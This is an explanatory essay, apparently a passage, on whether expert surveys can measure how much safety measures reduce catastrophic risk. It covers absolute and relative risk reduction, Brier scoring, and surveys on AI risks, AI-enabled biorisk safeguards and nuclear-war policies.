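# Can experts estimate how much safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe?

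## What an estimate of reduced risk claims

Expert elicitation is a set of survey methods in which specialists estimate quantities that nobody can yet measure, such as the chance of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Researchers use it when past data are scarce or absent. They sometimes ask for two estimates of the same risk, one assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are and one assuming that they take safety measures. The difference between the two is an estimated reduction in risk, which is naturally read as the value of the measures. Such pairs of estimates now exist for artificial intelligence, a field with no record of catastrophes to count.

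For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. In one part, respondents estimated the chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons development and the ability to copy themselves, would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The average estimate was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) under business as usual, where existing practices continue and nobody adds further AI-specific mitigations. It was 12% if organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The difference is 9.5 percentage points, which the paper rounds to 10.

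Saeri and colleagues describe such figures as summaries of expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and they did not ask which mitigations would work. Still, the gap amounts to a claim that a modest effort would remove nearly half of a large danger.

An estimate of reduced risk can be correct even if both percentages are wrong, depending on whether it means the difference in percentage points or the share of the risk removed. If the experts overstated both chances by 5 points, the true figures would be 16.5% and 7%, and the difference of 9.5 points would still be correct. If they instead reported twice the true chances, the true figures would be 10.75% and 6%. The mitigations would still remove 44% of the risk, but the difference would be 4.75 points, half of what the experts reported.

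### Absolute, relative and marginal reductions

If p0 is the baseline risk, without the measure, and p1 is the risk with it, the *absolute reduction* is p0 − p1, here 0.215 − 0.12 = 0.095. The *relative reduction* is (p0 − p1)/p0, here 0.095/0.215, or about 44%. The two can rank risks differently. For competitive dynamics, the danger that AI developers or states race one another into releasing unsafe systems, the estimate in the same survey falls from 16.6% to 7%. That is almost the same absolute reduction as for dangerous capabilities, but a relative reduction of 58%.

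Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the absolute reduction in risk matters more than the relative reduction for setting priorities. Halving a threat of 1 in 1,000 removes a hundred times as much risk as halving a threat of 1 in 100,000, though the relative reduction is 50% in both cases. They propose comparing policies by the absolute reduction divided by the policy's cost.

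The relative figure helps separate disagreement about how well a measure works from disagreement about how large the risk is. If one expert thinks a measure would cut a risk from 20% to 10% and another thinks it would cut it from 2% to 1%, their absolute estimates differ tenfold, but both think the measure would halve the risk. They disagree only about how large the risk was to begin with. The absolute reduction also can't exceed the baseline risk, so no measure can take 9.5 points off a risk of 5%. A large absolute reduction may therefore reflect little more than a high baseline, a possibility that Saeri and colleagues raise about their own results.

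Both figures describe the effect of a whole programme. A funder with another million dollars to spend needs the *marginal reduction*, the risk removed by one more unit of money or work, which can be far smaller than the programme's average. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock imagine three policies: one costs $1 million and cuts a risk by 1%, one costs $100 million and cuts it by 2%, and one costs $1 billion and cuts it by 5%. If the three are successive sizes of a single programme and the percentages are percentage points, the first $1 million removes one point, the next $99 million removes one more, at about a hundredth of a point per million, and the last $900 million removes three, at about a three-hundredth of a point per million. Someone who knew only that the full programme removed 5 points for $1 billion would estimate a two-hundredth of a point per million, which is far too low for the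 start of the programme and too high for the end. The policy with the lowest cost per point isn't always the best choice, because a funder with $100 million and no better use for it would remove more risk with the middle policy than with the small one. The 9.5 points in the AI survey are also the effect of a whole programme, and the survey question did not specify its contents or cost.

### Calibration and the Brier score

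Weather forecasters have been checking stated probabilities for decades, and most of the tools for doing so come from them. A forecaster has good *calibration* if her stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gave a 30% chance of rain.

Calibration alone is a weak test of a forecaster. *Calibeating* (2022) gives the example of two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while the other forecasts 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella.

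The *Brier score* tells them apart. For a single forecast it is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not; lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0 every day. The second scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 on wet days and (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 on dry ones, an average of 0.25. (Some researchers double the formula, so that the worst possible score is 2 instead of 1.)

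The score also rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster can't remove the first term, which is due to chance, but can reduce the second, the penalty for error, to zero only by setting p equal to q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, as *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) explains.

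Because the penalty is a squared difference, errors on small probabilities add little to it. *The problem with the Brier score* compares forecasts of 0% and 25% for an event with a true chance of 10%. The penalties are 0.01 and 0.0225, so the forecaster who called the event impossible scores better. For existential risks, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock instead recommend a logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Someone who says 0% and is wrong then scores minus infinity, which no later success can offset.

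### Why scoring fails for catastrophes averted

Suppose the mitigations go ahead and the five years pass without a catastrophe. That outcome can be compared with the 12% forecast but never with the 21.5%, which was for a world without added mitigations that did not happen. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Problem of causal inference* illustrates it with a patient, Joyce, who would live four more years with the standard treatment and one with a new surgery. Whichever she receives, her doctors see only one of the two outcomes, so they never observe the difference. Medical researchers work around this by treating some patients and not others and comparing averages, but they have many patients, and there is only one world in which to observe a global catastrophe. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) attribute the neglect of policy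 questions in forecasting tournaments partly to this problem, because organisers can rarely check answers about what a policy caused.

Even the path that does happen provides little evidence about the risk. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a study of heavy-rain forecasts, points out that a single outcome cannot prove a probability between 0% and 100% right or wrong. If the risk of catastrophe over five years was 12%, the chance of five quiet years was 88%. If the risk was 21.5%, the chance was still 78.5%, so five quiet years are only very slight evidence for the lower figure.

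Even a century of records may not show which of two forecasters is better. Suppose one puts the yearly risk of some catastrophe at 1% and the other at 2%, so that over 100 years the first expects about one catastrophe and the second about two. On the Brier score, the 1% forecaster does better by 0.0003 in each year without a catastrophe, and the 2% forecaster does better by 0.0197 in each year with one. Over the century, the 1% forecaster therefore has the better total if there is at most one catastrophe, and the 2% forecaster does if there are two or more. But if the true risk is 2% a year, there is a 40% chance of at most one catastrophe, which would give the wrong forecaster the better score. If the true risk is 1%, the chance of a wrong result is 26%. The logarithmic score does no better, because it also favors the 1% forecaster after one catastrophe and the 2% forecaster after two. The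 Brier score would need a record of roughly 2,000 years to identify the better forecaster 95% of the time, whichever is right, and that assumes that the risk stays constant and that someone survives each catastrophe to continue the record. A century of records could therefore easily fail to reveal a safety success as large as halving a yearly risk of 2%.

Seismologists also forecast rare events, but they can partly overcome the shortage of data by dividing a region into thousands of cells and scoring a forecast for each. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) simulates events with a probability of 0.001 per cell across 2,000 to 20,000 cells. It recommends checking, before looking at the observations, whether the expected amount of data would be enough to tell two forecasts apart. For forecasts of global catastrophe, it would not be.

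The best-known record of forecasting accuracy comes from more ordinary questions, so it does not show whether people can estimate the probability of very unlikely events. It belongs to the superforecasters, generalists who earned the name through measured accuracy in tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, report that across more than 400 questions the superforecasters' average Brier scores, where lower is better, were 25% to 70% lower than those of the comparison groups. However, the organisers had deliberately chosen questions with likelihoods between 10% and 90%, and as of 2022 nobody had tested whether the same skill extends to very low or very high probabilities. A good average score would not show skill at forecasting rare events either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example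 with 100 questions, half of them coin-flips and half of them events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and none on the coin-flips scores about 0.125, which is worse than the 0.1 or so scored by a forecaster with no insight into the rare events who does somewhat better than chance on the coin-flips.

Judging forecasters only by whether they warned of the disasters that occurred is worse, because it favours whoever always predicts disaster. The statistician Sebastian Lerch and coauthors call this the forecaster's dilemma. Counting correct predictions has the opposite fault. If the yearly risk is 1%, someone who declares every year safe is right 99% of the time. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) shows that as events become rarer, the ability to detect them has less effect on ordinary accuracy measures, until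 it has almost none.

### Four standards for a meaningful estimate

Nobody can directly score an estimate of reduced risk, so it helps to set a standard below full accuracy and specify what it is. An estimate can be meaningful in four senses, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to achieve.

An estimate of reduced risk claims that the measure lowers the risk rather than raising it. This claim can be wrong, because a safety measure can backfire, for instance by giving people the confidence to take larger risks. But agreement that a measure lowers the risk may carry little information. In the AI survey, the average severity fell for all 24 risks when the question assumed cost-effective efforts to address them, as one would expect.

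One possible claim is that measures with larger estimated reductions remove more risk than measures with smaller ones. A funder choosing between two projects of equal cost needs only this ranking. The survey of AI experts cannot provide it, because respondents judged one unspecified package of mitigations for each risk and never compared individual measures.

One possible claim is that the estimated reduction is close in size to the true one. People need this to decide whether a measure is worth its cost, because a policy worth paying for if it cuts risk by 9.5 percentage points may not be worth it if it cuts risk by half a point. Getting sizes roughly right does not guarantee a correct ranking, since small errors can reverse the order of measures with similar effects. Skill at one may also not bring skill at the other. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked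 academics and non-experts to forecast how 15 incentives would change people's effort at a task. The experts' average forecast was close to the results, and as a group they forecast more accurately than the non-experts, but they were no better at putting the incentives in the right order.

*Better decisions.* The claim here is that people who use the estimates choose better than they would have without them. In a scheme summarised by the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated a forecast's quality (how well it matches what happened) from its value (how much it benefits someone making a decision). Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote his remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value". Direction, ranking and size are matters of quality, but value also depends on what the decision-maker would have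 done otherwise.

Researchers disagree about whether AI risk estimates can pass this last test. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that they cannot in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, they argue, but existential risk from AI has no reference class, meaning a set of comparable past cases from which to take a starting rate. Tetlock and colleagues answer a related objection, about extreme risks in general, by pointing out that society cannot prepare fully for every threat someone can describe. It has to set priorities, and those depend on judgments of likelihood even if people refuse to state them as estimates.

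That reply seems right, but it shows only that somebody must judge, not whether a survey average is better than the tacit judgment it would replace. Tetlock and colleagues say it is unclear how far their own methods can improve forecasts of rare, high-impact events. Even knowing how accurate the numbers were would not settle the comparison. Funders can still choose the right project using estimates that are all three times too high, and a nearly perfect estimate changes nothing if they were going to fund that project anyway.

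## Surveys that asked for risk with and without safety measures

Most surveys about catastrophes have collected one number for each risk. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) review several surveys of specialists on nuclear war in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* In 1997, the median answer among 11 nuclear experts was a 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years, while 23 non-experts gave 30%. In 2005, 79 specialists in non-proliferation and national security put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%. Numbers like these measure how worried people are, but not how much they think good policy would reduce the risk.

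In three recent surveys, researchers asked respondents to estimate a risk, then to estimate it again assuming that people take precautions. The surveys covered AI, epidemics that people cause with AI's help, and nuclear war. They differed most in how much respondents knew about the precautions. The AI experts got one sentence, the biosecurity experts got a short list of safeguards, and the nuclear experts got written descriptions of six policies.

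### Twenty-four risks from AI

Saeri and colleagues ran their survey of AI experts as a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. Participants came from 37 countries and needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk. Of the 272 who took part, 214 completed every round. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of answers ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

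For each risk, the experts distributed 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once for business as usual and once for a world with pragmatic mitigations. One expert on discrimination by AI put 70 points on "substantial" harm and 30 on "severe" harm under business as usual. With mitigations, the expert put 60 on substantial and 20 on severe, which presumably left 20 for milder outcomes. This expert expected mitigations to help but gave catastrophe no points under business as usual, so the answer added nothing to the estimated reduction in catastrophic risk.

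The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is the average number of points that experts put on the top level, and Saeri and colleagues report that experts diverged sharply over how many to put there. The same average could come from a panel in which nearly everyone said about 20%, or from one in which a fifth of the members were almost certain of disaster and the rest saw next to no danger. A fall to 12% would mean that most people in the first panel expect mitigations to remove some of the risk, but in the second panel it could mean that about half of the alarmed minority think mitigations would prevent disaster.

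"Catastrophic" also covered more than mass death. The scale had ten areas of harm, and its top level included a total surveillance state and "authoritarian lock-in", meaning authoritarian rule that nobody can reverse, as well as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different harms in mind. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. Losses could also reach $100 billion gradually, without a single disaster. Another expert on discrimination wrote that pragmatic efforts would struggle to keep losses below $20 billion a year. At that rate, accumulated losses would reach the threshold in five years.

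This broad definition helps explain why the estimates are so much higher than some others. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but with a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of 1 million. The respondents differ too. Specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than colleagues who don't. A low estimate of the risk also limits how large a reduction a respondent can attribute to mitigations, since someone who puts the risk at 0.35% cannot report a reduction of 9.5 percentage points.

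The table below shows the chance of catastrophe for seven of the risks. Most of the percentages come from Saeri and colleagues. The 17% for misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones, is the remaining 9% plus the reported fall of 8 points. The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from PPC Land, a trade news site.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Absolute reduction (points) | Relative reduction |
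|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 | 58% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9.0 | 43% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7.0 | 39% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 5.8 | 45% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 | 29% |

The rows are sorted by absolute reduction, largest first. Sorting by relative reduction would move misalignment from fourth to second and false information from sixth to third.

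Some of these differences are too small to rely on. The figures for pragmatic mitigations are rounded to whole percentage points, and rounding alone could change the order of misalignment, false information, dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics would still have the largest relative reduction and environmental harm the smallest. Sampling error is larger than rounding error. For weapons and cyberattacks, the 95% confidence interval on the business-as-usual figure runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. The same experts answered for both scenarios, so the difference between their answers may be more precise than either answer alone. Even so, if the reductions for two risks differ by only a point or two, that is weak evidence that one risk is easier to reduce.

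Competitive dynamics is a strange risk to come first, because Saeri and colleagues argue that competition discourages precaution, since a developer that slows down bears the disadvantage while everyone shares the benefit. Yet the experts expected modest efforts to remove more than half of this risk. One explanation is that the experts had to take those efforts as given, and organisations that all make an effort on safety have already partly stopped racing.

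The average severity score, which takes account of all five levels of harm, fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. The smallest improvement was about two-thirds of the largest, across risks as different as toxic content, job losses and cyberattacks. Perhaps a general effort would help about equally everywhere, or perhaps the experts took a similar amount off every risk because they knew only that the measures were cost-effective.

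The reductions also cannot be added up. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the 24 probabilities into one figure, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. For example, a bioweapon designed with AI could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. Preventing one attack with it would lower both estimates, so adding the reductions would count the same benefit twice.

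### Epidemics that people cause with AI

The Forecasting Research Institute told its respondents what the safeguards were. Its paper *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The survey asked how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

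Respondents then revised this forecast for several hypothetical advances in AI. The median expert's forecast rose to 1.5% if models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Models reached that level years before most respondents expected. To study safeguards, the researchers described a more direct danger, in which AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if 50% of non-experts could do this.

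The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the precautions. Developers of the most advanced models would have to keep the models' weights private, so that nobody could download a model and strip out its protections, and guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give forbidden help. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. With all these precautions in place, the median expert's risk estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%.

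Safeguards would cut the estimated yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points, from 1.25% to 0.4%, a 68% reduction. But the experts had already put the risk at 0.3% before they considered the AI advance, so the advance added 0.95 points. Safeguards would remove 0.85 of those points, or 89% of the added risk. The yearly risk would still be a third higher than the 0.3% baseline.

The 89% is probably a little too high, because the baseline was a forecast for the real 2028, not for a world without this advance. An expert who thought the advance might happen would already have included some of the danger in the 0.3%. Suppose she gave it a 10% chance. Her baseline would then be the average of two possible worlds, with weights of 10% and 90%:

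0.3 = 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × r

where r is the risk, in percent, if the advance does not happen. Solving for r gives about 0.19%. The advance would then add 1.06 points instead of 0.95, and the safeguards would remove about 80% of the addition. The 68% doesn't change, because it makes no use of the baseline.

The same assumption matters when deciding whether to pay for safeguards, because the experts' figure of 0.85 points applies only if half of non-experts could make influenza. If the chance of that is 10%, the safeguards' expected benefit in this scenario is only 0.085 points a year. They might also reduce the risk in other scenarios, which the experts' figure doesn't include. For example, screening DNA orders could stop people who never use AI.

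The figures also depend on evidence that is still coming in. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters saw the results of a randomised trial that tested whether access to LLMs improves people's laboratory skills. Most of them then slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the forecasts moved closer together. When the forecast risk is lower, an equally effective safeguard removes fewer percentage points.

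### Six policies against nuclear war

The nuclear survey comes closest to measuring the effects of separate policies. The same institute worked on it with the Open Nuclear Network. Between March and May 2024, 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters completed a first questionnaire, and all but three went on to a second one, about policies, that summer. The median participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

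The main question was the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. The middle half of the experts gave answers from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters from 0.15% to 2.3%. In a shorter survey of 401 members of the public, the median was 10%.

Participants then estimated how this probability would change under each of six policies:

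- a secure communications network that links the leaders of all nuclear-armed states in a crisis
- "failsafe reviews", in which each of these states looks for ways that an accident or false alarm could lead to a launch and plans how to prevent it
- a joint framework among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council for assessing AI in nuclear command systems, with a moratorium on high-risk uses
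- ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by all nuclear-armed states
- a treaty to stop making fissile material for weapons
- an end to the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike

The instructions asked participants to count only what the policy itself would cause. For instance, an arms control agreement between the United States and Russia might lower the risk by limiting the number of weapons. It would also be a sign that the two countries were getting along better, but participants were to ignore that. The AI survey's description of the two scenarios didn't include such an instruction.

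Williams and colleagues report the following medians. The shares are relative reductions, and the points are absolute reductions.

| Policy | Experts: share | Experts: points | Superforecasters: share | Superforecasters: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis network | 25% | 0.85 | 15% | 0.1 |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 0.5 | 10% | 0.1 |
| AI risk assessment | 20% | 0.5 | 7% | 0.04 |
| Test ban | 10% | 0.05 | 5% | 0.01 |
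| End of sole authority | 10% | 0.1 | 3% | 0.02 |
| Fissile material treaty | 9% | 0.01 | 3% | 0.01 |
| All six together | 50% | 2 | 42% | 0.3 |

The experts and superforecasters disagree much more about the size of the risk than about the proportion of it the policies would remove. The experts estimate that the whole bundle would cut the risk by 50%, and the superforecasters estimate 42%, but the experts' absolute reduction is nearly seven times as large. These figures assume that governments adopt the policies. The median expert gave the crisis network, the most popular of the six, only a 15% chance of being adopted.

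### Do the separate effects fit the bundle?

The expected combined effect of the six policies depends on how they work. If each blocks a different route to war, the shares of risk they remove add up. If each removes a fixed share of whatever risk the others leave, the share of risk that remains is the product of the shares each would leave on its own. If they all block the same route, together they reduce the risk no more than the best single policy does.

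For the experts, adding the shares gives a reduction of 94%. Multiplying the shares of risk that would remain after each policy gives 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.91 = 0.35, a reduction of 65%. The best single policy gives 25%. The experts' answer for the bundle was 50%, which suggests they expected a good deal of overlap. That would make sense, since a crisis network and failsafe reviews could both stop a false alarm from becoming a war. For the superforecasters, adding gives 43%, multiplying gives 36% and the best single policy gives 15%. Their answer of 42% suggests they expected almost no overlap.

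The same check gives a different result in percentage points. The experts' six absolute reductions add up to 2.01 points, almost exactly the 2 points they gave for the bundle. By this measure, the experts, too, expected no overlap.

The contradiction arises because each figure is a median, and the median answers to different questions may come from different people. Suppose three people judge two policies. Ann thinks the first policy cuts the risk by 30% and the second does nothing, Ben thinks the reverse, and Cara thinks each cuts it by 10%. Each person adds the two effects, so Ann and Ben say 30% for the pair and Cara says 20%. The median is 10% for each policy but 30% for the pair, so the policies seem to reinforce each other even though none of the three people believes they do.

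The published medians pass only a weak consistency check. The bundle's estimated effect is larger than any single policy's and, allowing for rounding, no larger than the six effects added together. Testing whether respondents expected the policies' effects to overlap would require comparing each person's answer for the bundle with that person's six separate answers.

Multiplying medians is just as unreliable. The median expert thought the fissile material treaty would cut the risk by 9%, and the median baseline risk was 5%, so multiplying them gives a reduction of 0.45 percentage points. The median of the experts' own absolute reductions was 0.01 points, 45 times smaller. Because 42% of experts expected no effect at all, that median was bound to be close to zero.

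Another part of the survey allows a rougher check on failsafe reviews. The median expert estimated a 1.3% chance that a state would launch nuclear weapons before 2030 because it mistakenly believed it was under attack. Such a launch would raise the median expert's forecast of catastrophe from 5% to about 15%. If the yearly chance of a mistaken launch stayed the same until 2045, the total chance would be about 4.6%. Catastrophes that involve a mistaken launch would then account for about 0.046 × 15 = 0.7 of the 5 percentage points, or 14% of the risk. Reviews that prevented every mistaken launch would therefore remove at most 14% of the risk, but the median expert estimated that reviews would remove 20%.

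This calculation also combines medians, so it can't show that any participant was inconsistent. Some participants expected the reviews to improve decisions in a deliberate escalation as well, which could explain the difference. Others were sceptical because they thought accidents contributed little to the danger. The median participant would not change their forecast of catastrophe if they learned of an accidental detonation, and about 15% of participants would lower theirs, some because the shock might prompt governments to act.

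### The spread of the answers

The experts also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. For the whole bundle, the middle half of the experts gave relative reductions from 31% to 80%. The range is proportionally wider in percentage points, from 0.18 to 5, because they also disagreed about the baseline risk. They disagreed even more about the crisis network. A quarter thought it would reduce the risk by 0.02 percentage points or less, and another quarter by 4.4 points or more, over 200 times as much.

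Experts who supported the network cited the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example of why leaders need to be able to talk. Sceptics replied that some states already leave their hotlines unused, that a hostile government could use the network to spread false information, and that better communication doesn't remove the causes of conflict. Still, 89% of the experts thought the network would lower the risk, and none thought it would raise the risk.

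Ending the president's sole authority divided them more. 64% of the experts expected it to reduce the risk, but 8% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters thought it would increase the risk. Those who expected an increase argued that the change would slow the United States down in a crisis and make its deterrent less credible. A few experts (3%) thought that adopting all six policies would raise the risk, because such a large change would be destabilising.

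Some respondents also had trouble with the arithmetic of probability. In the first questionnaire, they gave one forecast assuming some event happened and another assuming it didn't. The overall forecast has to lie between the two because it is an average of them. If a person puts the overall chance of nuclear catastrophe at 5%, it can't be 4% both if China invades Taiwan and if it doesn't. Williams and colleagues dropped answers that broke this rule or contradicted the respondent's own written explanation. They removed fewer than 5% of the forecasts, but 50 of the 151 participants had at least one removed. The participants were specialists and proven forecasters who had spent hours on the task, so respondents in a quicker survey might well make more such mistakes. These errors can be larger than the estimated reduction in risk.

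### How the reductions compare across surveys

The three surveys' risk reductions can't be compared directly to see where safety work would do the most good, because they cover different periods. The AI experts' reduction for dangerous capabilities is 9.5 percentage points over five years, the biosecurity experts' is 0.85 points over one year, and the nuclear experts' is 2 points over about two decades. If the annual biological risk stayed the same for five years, the total would be 6.1% without safeguards and 2.0% with them, a reduction of about 4 points. The nuclear bundle reduces risk by only about 0.1 points per year.

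The outcomes also differ. The nuclear question required more than 10 million deaths, a hundred times as many as the biological one, while the AI scale also included financial and political disasters in which nobody dies. The biological reduction applies only if AI has already enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. These numbers therefore can't be used to rank the three fields, even if they are all accurate.

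The relative reductions are easier to compare, and they are similar even though the packages have little in common and one had no stated contents. They are 44% for dangerous capabilities, 68% for the biological safeguards, and 50% and 42% for the nuclear bundle. Serious efforts may tend to remove about half of a large risk, or people may say "about half" when a package sounds sensible but nobody knows how well it would work. The nuclear respondents did distinguish between single policies, with medians from 3% to 25%, so they were not halving everything. Researchers could test the second explanation by describing the same package at two levels of ambition to different groups of experts, or by including a package that specialists know to be useless.

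## What respondents take "without mitigation" to mean

The surveys also measured their reductions from different starting points. Saeri and colleagues asked AI experts to imagine a world that adds no further measures. Williams and colleagues compared each nuclear policy with the respondent's ordinary forecast, for the world as they expected it to turn out. A survey could use at least four baselines:

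- *No safety work*: nobody does anything about the risk, and people abandon the precautions they already take.
- *Today's work frozen*: existing safeguards stay exactly as they are while the technology keeps changing.
- *Today's trends continued*: safety work keeps growing or shrinking at its recent pace.
- *An unconditional forecast*: the respondent estimates the risk all things considered, and so allows for any laws, inventions and reactions to accidents that seem likely.

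Suppose experts agree that a package of measures would bring some risk down to 12%. They could still report very different reductions, as these invented figures show.

| Baseline | Risk without the package | Absolute reduction (points) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety work | 40% | 28 | 70% |
| Today's work frozen | 25% | 13 | 52% |
| Today's trends continued | 20% | 8 | 40% |
| Unconditional forecast | 16% | 4 | 25% |

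Only the baseline of no safety work measures the total effect of safety work, while the others measure the effect of adding to existing work. The order of the rows can also change, because if protections are decaying, letting the trend continue is more dangerous than freezing today's arrangements. Some nuclear respondents who gave high forecasts pointed to the weakening of arms control agreements, so they might well have considered a freeze safer.

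### How the wording slips

In the AI survey's business-as-usual scenario, organisations and governments "continue their existing practices" but "do not implement additional AI-specific risk ...". These two conditions can conflict. If a developer's existing practice is to write new safeguards for each new model, it can't continue that practice without adding mitigations. Experts will imagine today's trends continuing if they give more weight to the first condition, or today's work frozen if they give more weight to the second. "AI-specific" also does not exclude general protections such as product liability law or ordinary computer security, which some experts may have counted and others not.

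The experts in the survey were judging only the effect of additional efforts. MIT Sloan's press release first describes the scenario accurately, as current trajectories "without additional intervention", but its next sentence gives the results for current trajectories "without mitigation". A reader could easily take 21.5% as the risk from dangerous capabilities if nobody did anything, and the fall to 12% as the effect of all AI safety work.

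Some experts seem to have read the scenario the same way. One, commenting on people's overreliance on AI, wrote that "without any mitigation, we are bound to be doomed". Others described protections that keep improving but fall behind the threats. An expert on the security of AI systems wrote that under business as usual the attack surface "expands faster than hardening", which assumes that some hardening continues. Saeri and colleagues published only a few comments on each risk, so we can tell that readings differed but not how common each one was.

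Another expert asked whether "harm" meant harm in absolute terms or harm compared with a world without AI. The expert's example was a formula for estimating kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups, so people in those groups are less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover, getting rid of the formula might not save them. Similarly, an expert on inequality pointed out that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each lost a year's work, the $100 billion in lost income would count as catastrophic even if AI made society better off overall. Experts who subtract the benefits of AI from its harms will start from a lower baseline than experts who count only the harms.

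### One sentence, many packages

The mitigation scenario was even vaguer. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts "may have imagined different policy packages", which adds noise to the comparison. They kept the description short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor answers to a number whose practical meaning is unclear even to specialists. They also worried that a detailed scenario would force experts to accept policy assumptions they might reasonably dispute. The six experts who tried out the survey while thinking aloud took "pragmatic mitigations" to mean realistic near-term measures.

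Realistic measures can still differ greatly. For dangerous capabilities, one expert listed controls on computing power, mandatory tests before release and incident reporting. An expert on misalignment attributed much of the reduction to slower AI progress, which is a substantial measure. On power centralisation, one expert assumed that mitigations "target safety, not competition" and so expected little from them. Another expert thought the pragmatic answer to AI-enabled cyberattacks was for all sides to have the capability, so that they reach a kind of equilibrium.

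Calling these differences "noise" may therefore understate the problem. Random differences between experts tend to average out, but each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so different people rated different risks. If specialists in dangerous capabilities tend to imagine strict regulation and specialists in power centralisation tend to imagine safety filters, a larger sample won't remove the difference. The survey would then show a larger reduction for dangerous capabilities partly because the experts who rated that risk had pictured stronger measures.

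Some experts also doubted that anyone would adopt the measures. One wrote that there was "no realistic chance" of states creating strong enough incentives against false information, and asked why companies would then act. Experts were supposed to assume that organisations and governments make an effort, but this one seems to have been forecasting whether they would. Such answers combine a measure's effect with its chance of adoption. Someone who thinks a measure would halve a risk, but has a 20% chance of being adopted, might report a reduction of 10% instead of 50%.

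### When the baseline already includes the measure

The chance of adoption can also distort the estimate from the other side, through the baseline. Suppose a risk is 20% without a measure and 10% with it, and the measure is 90% likely to happen anyway. The unconditional forecast is then

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%

or 0.55 of the risk without the measure. If a survey asks for this forecast and then for a forecast given the measure, the answers will be 11% and 10%. The measure halves the risk, but the survey shows a reduction of only 1 percentage point, or 9%.

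In general, if a measure removes a share *r* of the risk and has a probability *q* of happening anyway, the survey will show a relative reduction of

r(1 − q) / (1 − qr)

This assumes that we learn nothing else about the world from the measure's adoption, which is often untrue. For a measure that halves the risk, the formula gives these results.

| Chance that the measure happens anyway | Reduction the survey would show |
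|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 15% | 46% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
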